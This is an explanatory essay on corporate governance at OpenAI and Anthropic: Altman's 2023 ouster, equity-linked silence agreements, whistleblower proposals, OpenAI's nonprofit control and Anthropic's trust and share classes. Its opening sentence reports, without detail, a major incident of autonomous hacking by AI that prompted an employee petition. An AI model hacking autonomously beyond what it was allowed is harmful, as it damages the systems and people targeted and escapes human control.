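In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition asking governments to help slow AI development. The petition followed a major incident of autonomous hacking by AI, according to Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026).

The February signers had asked their employers to take a common position, but OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within days. A government can bind every company in its territory at once, so a company that slows down doesn't lose customers to a domestic rival that carries on. It would need agreements with other countries to stop foreign rivals from gaining instead. The petitioners turned to governments five months after the US government had punished an AI company for keeping its own limits. A government can object to a supplier's restrictions on its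 army and still impose restrictions on the supplier, but the petitioners had little reason to expect the US government to be sympathetic.

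## Who could overrule safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft and other investors also wanted him back. Although the board had full legal power over the company, he returned four days after his dismissal. After a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit still formally controls the company. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between its founders and a trust that elects most of the directors.

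### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Investors had accepted this in the subsidiary's operating agreement, which included advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

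Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). It gave no examples and didn't mention a dispute about safety.

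Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. The company also offered jobs at matching pay to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. The staff letter appeared the same day, and Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it.

Microsoft's job offer made the threat to resign believable, because the engineers could leave without giving up a salary or having to look for work. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to use its technology, so it could have carried on much of the work. The directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have had almost no staff.

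Other investors had fewer options, since they couldn't vote the directors out. Forbes reported that they discussed making the board's position untenable through a staff revolt, a lawsuit and Microsoft withholding computing credits. Reuters reported that some were taking legal advice. It isn't clear that any of them acted on these plans, or needed to once nearly all the staff had signed the letter calling for the board to resign.

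Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo remained on the board after Altman returned. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Pressure explains the decision to reinstate Altman better than it explains most of the others described so far, because staff and investors asked for a specific change before the board agreed to it, and no law or court required it. But staff and investors pressed at the same time, and Microsoft's offer strengthened the employees' threat, so their effects can't be measured separately.

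### What the directors and the staff wanted

Accounts differ on whether the board dismissed Altman over safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new directors, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about product safety. Two months later, Toner said in a podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Taylor, by then the chairman, replied that the review had found that safety was not the reason.

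The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety checks can't supervise safety, even if no particular model worries them.

Later testimony supports the complaint about Altman's honesty. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, sued the company over its turn towards profit, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, which makes it less likely that one alarming discovery caused the dismissal. Former directors also testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell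 a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The jury ruled against Musk, but his case wasn't about whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever also testified that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He was badly wrong, and the directors had done little to win them over. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had never supplied evidence for their allegations, and accused them of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The nonprofit board could defend that statement, since its duty was to humanity, not to the company's survival. But to employees, it meant that the directors were prepared to lose the company, the research and everyone's shares.

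The influence of employees' shares is harder to judge. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of those shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in a sale earlier that year. The crisis put the deal in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned.

Suppose an employee held shares worth $500,000 at the earlier valuation of $29 billion. At $86 billion, those shares would be worth about $1.5 million. If the employee thought that keeping Altman out gave a 50% chance of the shares falling back to their old value, the expected loss would be about $500,000. If the company collapsed, the employee would lose the whole $1.5 million. An employee who privately agreed with the board would still have had a strong financial reason to sign.

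Employees could have signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft out of loyalty to Altman or anger at his unexplained firing, and their signatures don't show which. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and that many did not want to work for Microsoft. The threat may partly have been a bluff, though the directors would have taken an enormous risk by testing it. The episode is therefore poor evidence that 700 people had weighed the board's safety concerns and rejected them.

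### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI's equity also gave former employees a reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The employee in the example would have had to risk $1.5 million to keep the right to say publicly that OpenAI was careless.

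Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he'd lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people can't afford to lose that much, so hearing few complaints from a company's former staff doesn't mean they had few.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from its share sales, which would have been nearly as bad as losing the shares because there was no public market for them. Within days of the first article, OpenAI dropped the practice and told most former employees that it would not enforce the promises they had made.

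The company backed down very quickly after press coverage based on documents and former employees who were willing to talk, and it lost no customers as a result. Similarly, Microsoft acted on Unit 8200 only after a newspaper had published the evidence.

Anthropic has faced a similar accusation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's allegation that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. Severance agreements normally offer a departing employee extra money, so this isn't quite the same as threatening to take away shares that someone has already earned.

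On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories, including all four who were still employed there, withheld their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested financial benefits.
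- Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- Companies would let current and former staff criticise them publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last request is the most contentious. A company can reasonably fear that an employee who misjudges a risk will publish a method for making a weapon or give its research to a competitor. To address this, the signatories asked for good internal channels first and accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that concerned the signatories weren't illegal.

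In September 2025, California enacted part of the letter's proposals in SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither the letter nor the law gives staff power to stop a release, but they make it easier to give a board or regulator information that managers would rather withhold. The four directors of 2023 had complained that they lacked such information.

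### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

After Altman's return, investors pressed for a different structure. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in spring 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. This is the clearest known case of an investor making funding depend on an AI company's governance. The condition concerned who controlled OpenAI and how investors shared in its profits, not any particular use of ChatGPT.

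Twelve former employees told a court in April 2025 that the nonprofit should keep control of OpenAI. In May, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have obstructed OpenAI's planned restructuring, so they probably influenced the decision more than the former employees did.

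OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the business. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, under terms agreed with California's attorney general. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

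A director in 2026 therefore has clearer written instructions than the directors had in 2023, but the people who can halt a release may be reluctant to do so. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to overrule him to stop it. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

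OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between the Foundation's board and the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, who can observe the commercial board's meetings but can't vote in them.

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that any of this changes the balance of power. He told Gioino that the new directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, and he expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure gets in the way of a stock-market listing. In a paper with Idan Reiter, Fried compares OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced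 it would stop an Israeli licensee from selling its ice cream. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, amid boycotts and withdrawals by state pension funds. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors failed in the same way, since Altman stayed while the people most worried about safety left. But three companies are a small sample for concluding that such boards backfire, and Unilever's fall in value over several months had other causes as well. A board that never acts for fear of a backlash also protects no one. Still, the difficulty Fried and Reiter describe is real, because boards that can ignore investors may still depend on them for money and on employees to do the work.

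### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic designed its structure early, before investors had much reason to resist it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a trust with the power over time to elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements prevent trustees from having a financial interest in the company. The trustees therefore avoid the conflict of interest that the OpenAI employee with $1.5 million of shares had.

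Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added a second centre of power. The company described five classes of share in its prospectus, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
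| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors, so they decide those three seats whenever they agree. Selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute that 50.1%. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the vote. Alphabet's founders also control a majority of votes, but they had to keep a much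 larger stake to do so.

If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a board candidate and 40% oppose, the final result is also 60% to 40%. The Class A shareholders then decide the outcome, so public investors have the most influence when the founders are divided.

Some of Anthropic's largest investors hold Class N shares, which carry no vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, together more than a quarter of the company. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Class N shares normally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so such a buyer could vote Amazon's shares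 even though Amazon can't.

The trust elects the other four directors through its single Class T share. Its trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth position was empty.

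The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but its appointees haven't always held one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong writer loops, reports that only three of the trust's four seats were filled in early October because Jay Kreps, a technology executive, had resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie under the charter then in force.

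The trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, only in mid-April, so its four directors seem to have served together for just a few weeks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview that same month, so a new board majority is unlikely to explain the decision. Trustees who favoured the limited release agreed with the managers who announced it, so their support doesn't show whether the trust could overrule management.

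### Who could remove the trust's powers

Critics have asked for years whether shareholders could abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early forum post, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found thresholds of 75% and 85% of certain shareholder votes in an earlier charter, but left open whether these were the ones Anthropic had described.

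In June 2026 Fried and Reiter still understood that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and dismiss the directors it had appointed. Fried liked this because he thought trustees who could lose their positions would push the company towards its mission without going so far that investors revolted. But such a trust can't protect a restriction that most investors strongly dislike.

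loops found no such power in the charter of September 2026, which allowed the conversion of the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve it therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. A Wall Street Journal article carried in German by Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) made the same complaint days before the prospectus appeared. It described the trust as able to block important decisions under terms that nobody outside could read.

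Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving decisive power to insiders, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' part in this depends on their Class E shares, which Anthropic limits to voting on certain matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls these matters "specified protections". Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Changing the trust's powers appears to be one of the protected matters. None of these descriptions gives employees a vote on usage policies, military contracts or model releases, which are management decisions.

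Anthropic has given its employees a legal part in disputes between its founders and the trust, which they could use to defend the trust or oppose it. If the founders wanted to get rid of the trust because it was blocking a dangerous release, employees who had joined for the sake of safety could refuse. But if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders and staff could combine against it, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI in 2023, and they would have a formal vote instead of needing to threaten to resign. Many employees also own shares that a cautious board could make less valuable.

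### Can investors still reach a use restriction?

A fund that owned 5% of the Class A shares and thought Fable's biology filters cost too much revenue could file a shareholder proposal, but the founders could defeat it. The founders could also defeat the fund's candidates for three of the board seats, and the fund would have no vote on the other four. If the fund sold its shares, Anthropic would lose no cash.

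Anthropic doesn't urgently need more cash from investors either. According to Zinner, it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. It had $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026. The offering has therefore made it harder for any one investor to demand looser restrictions in return for money. That protection will weaken as the rest of Anthropic's computing commitments come due.

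Suppliers keep more influence over Anthropic than the fund does, even without votes. Google will provide another $10 billion of financing if certain conditions are met, and the chipmaker AMD will buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as it delivers its chips. Contracts also govern what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that none of this shows that a supplier has used its rights to press Anthropic. No investor visibly threatened to use such leverage during the dispute with the Pentagon, although several wanted a quieter approach.

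Market pressure may be more likely to act through employees. An employee with 20,000 shares had $1.66 million in stock at the offer price of $83. If investors disliked a new restriction and the price fell by 10%, the employee would lose $166,000 on paper and see the loss the same day. But the listing also gives the company less power to punish critics by excluding them from share sales it organises, because employees can sell on the stock exchange instead.

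Customers can get past all of these protections. They forced Anthropic to change its data-storage rule in less than three months without owning any shares. The structure also doesn't stop the founders from dropping a restriction themselves. It protects their decisions from shareholders, whether they decide to keep a filter or remove it. If they removed one, the trust could elect directors who would object, but that would take longer than releasing a model.

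Several critics think the trust is too weak to do even that. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) collects their remarks to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, pointed out that trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions, a limit Popular AI also finds in the prospectus. One former Anthropic employee doubted that the trust "has any meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor, said that the founders and the trust hold the real power between them, and that outsiders can only decide whether to believe they will balance society's interests properly.

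Chaudhry's objection is correct but would apply to most boards, which also leave daily decisions to managers and act mainly by replacing them. A more specific weakness is that the prospectus doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a powerful and dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to refer that decision to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has written power to make that decision, though its members are closer to the company than Anthropic's trustees are supposed to be. Frazier also noted that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

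Anthropic's founders in effect elect themselves, and its trustees appoint one another. If both groups made the same mistake, public shareholders would have no vote that could correct it. Defenders of founder control can answer that somebody has to decide, and ordinary shareholders at other companies have rejected nearly every request for more scrutiny of AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes founders whose small stakes would otherwise have left them with little say against such shareholders.

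The founders' share lapses once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days. The Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but regards it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in technical AI safety research.
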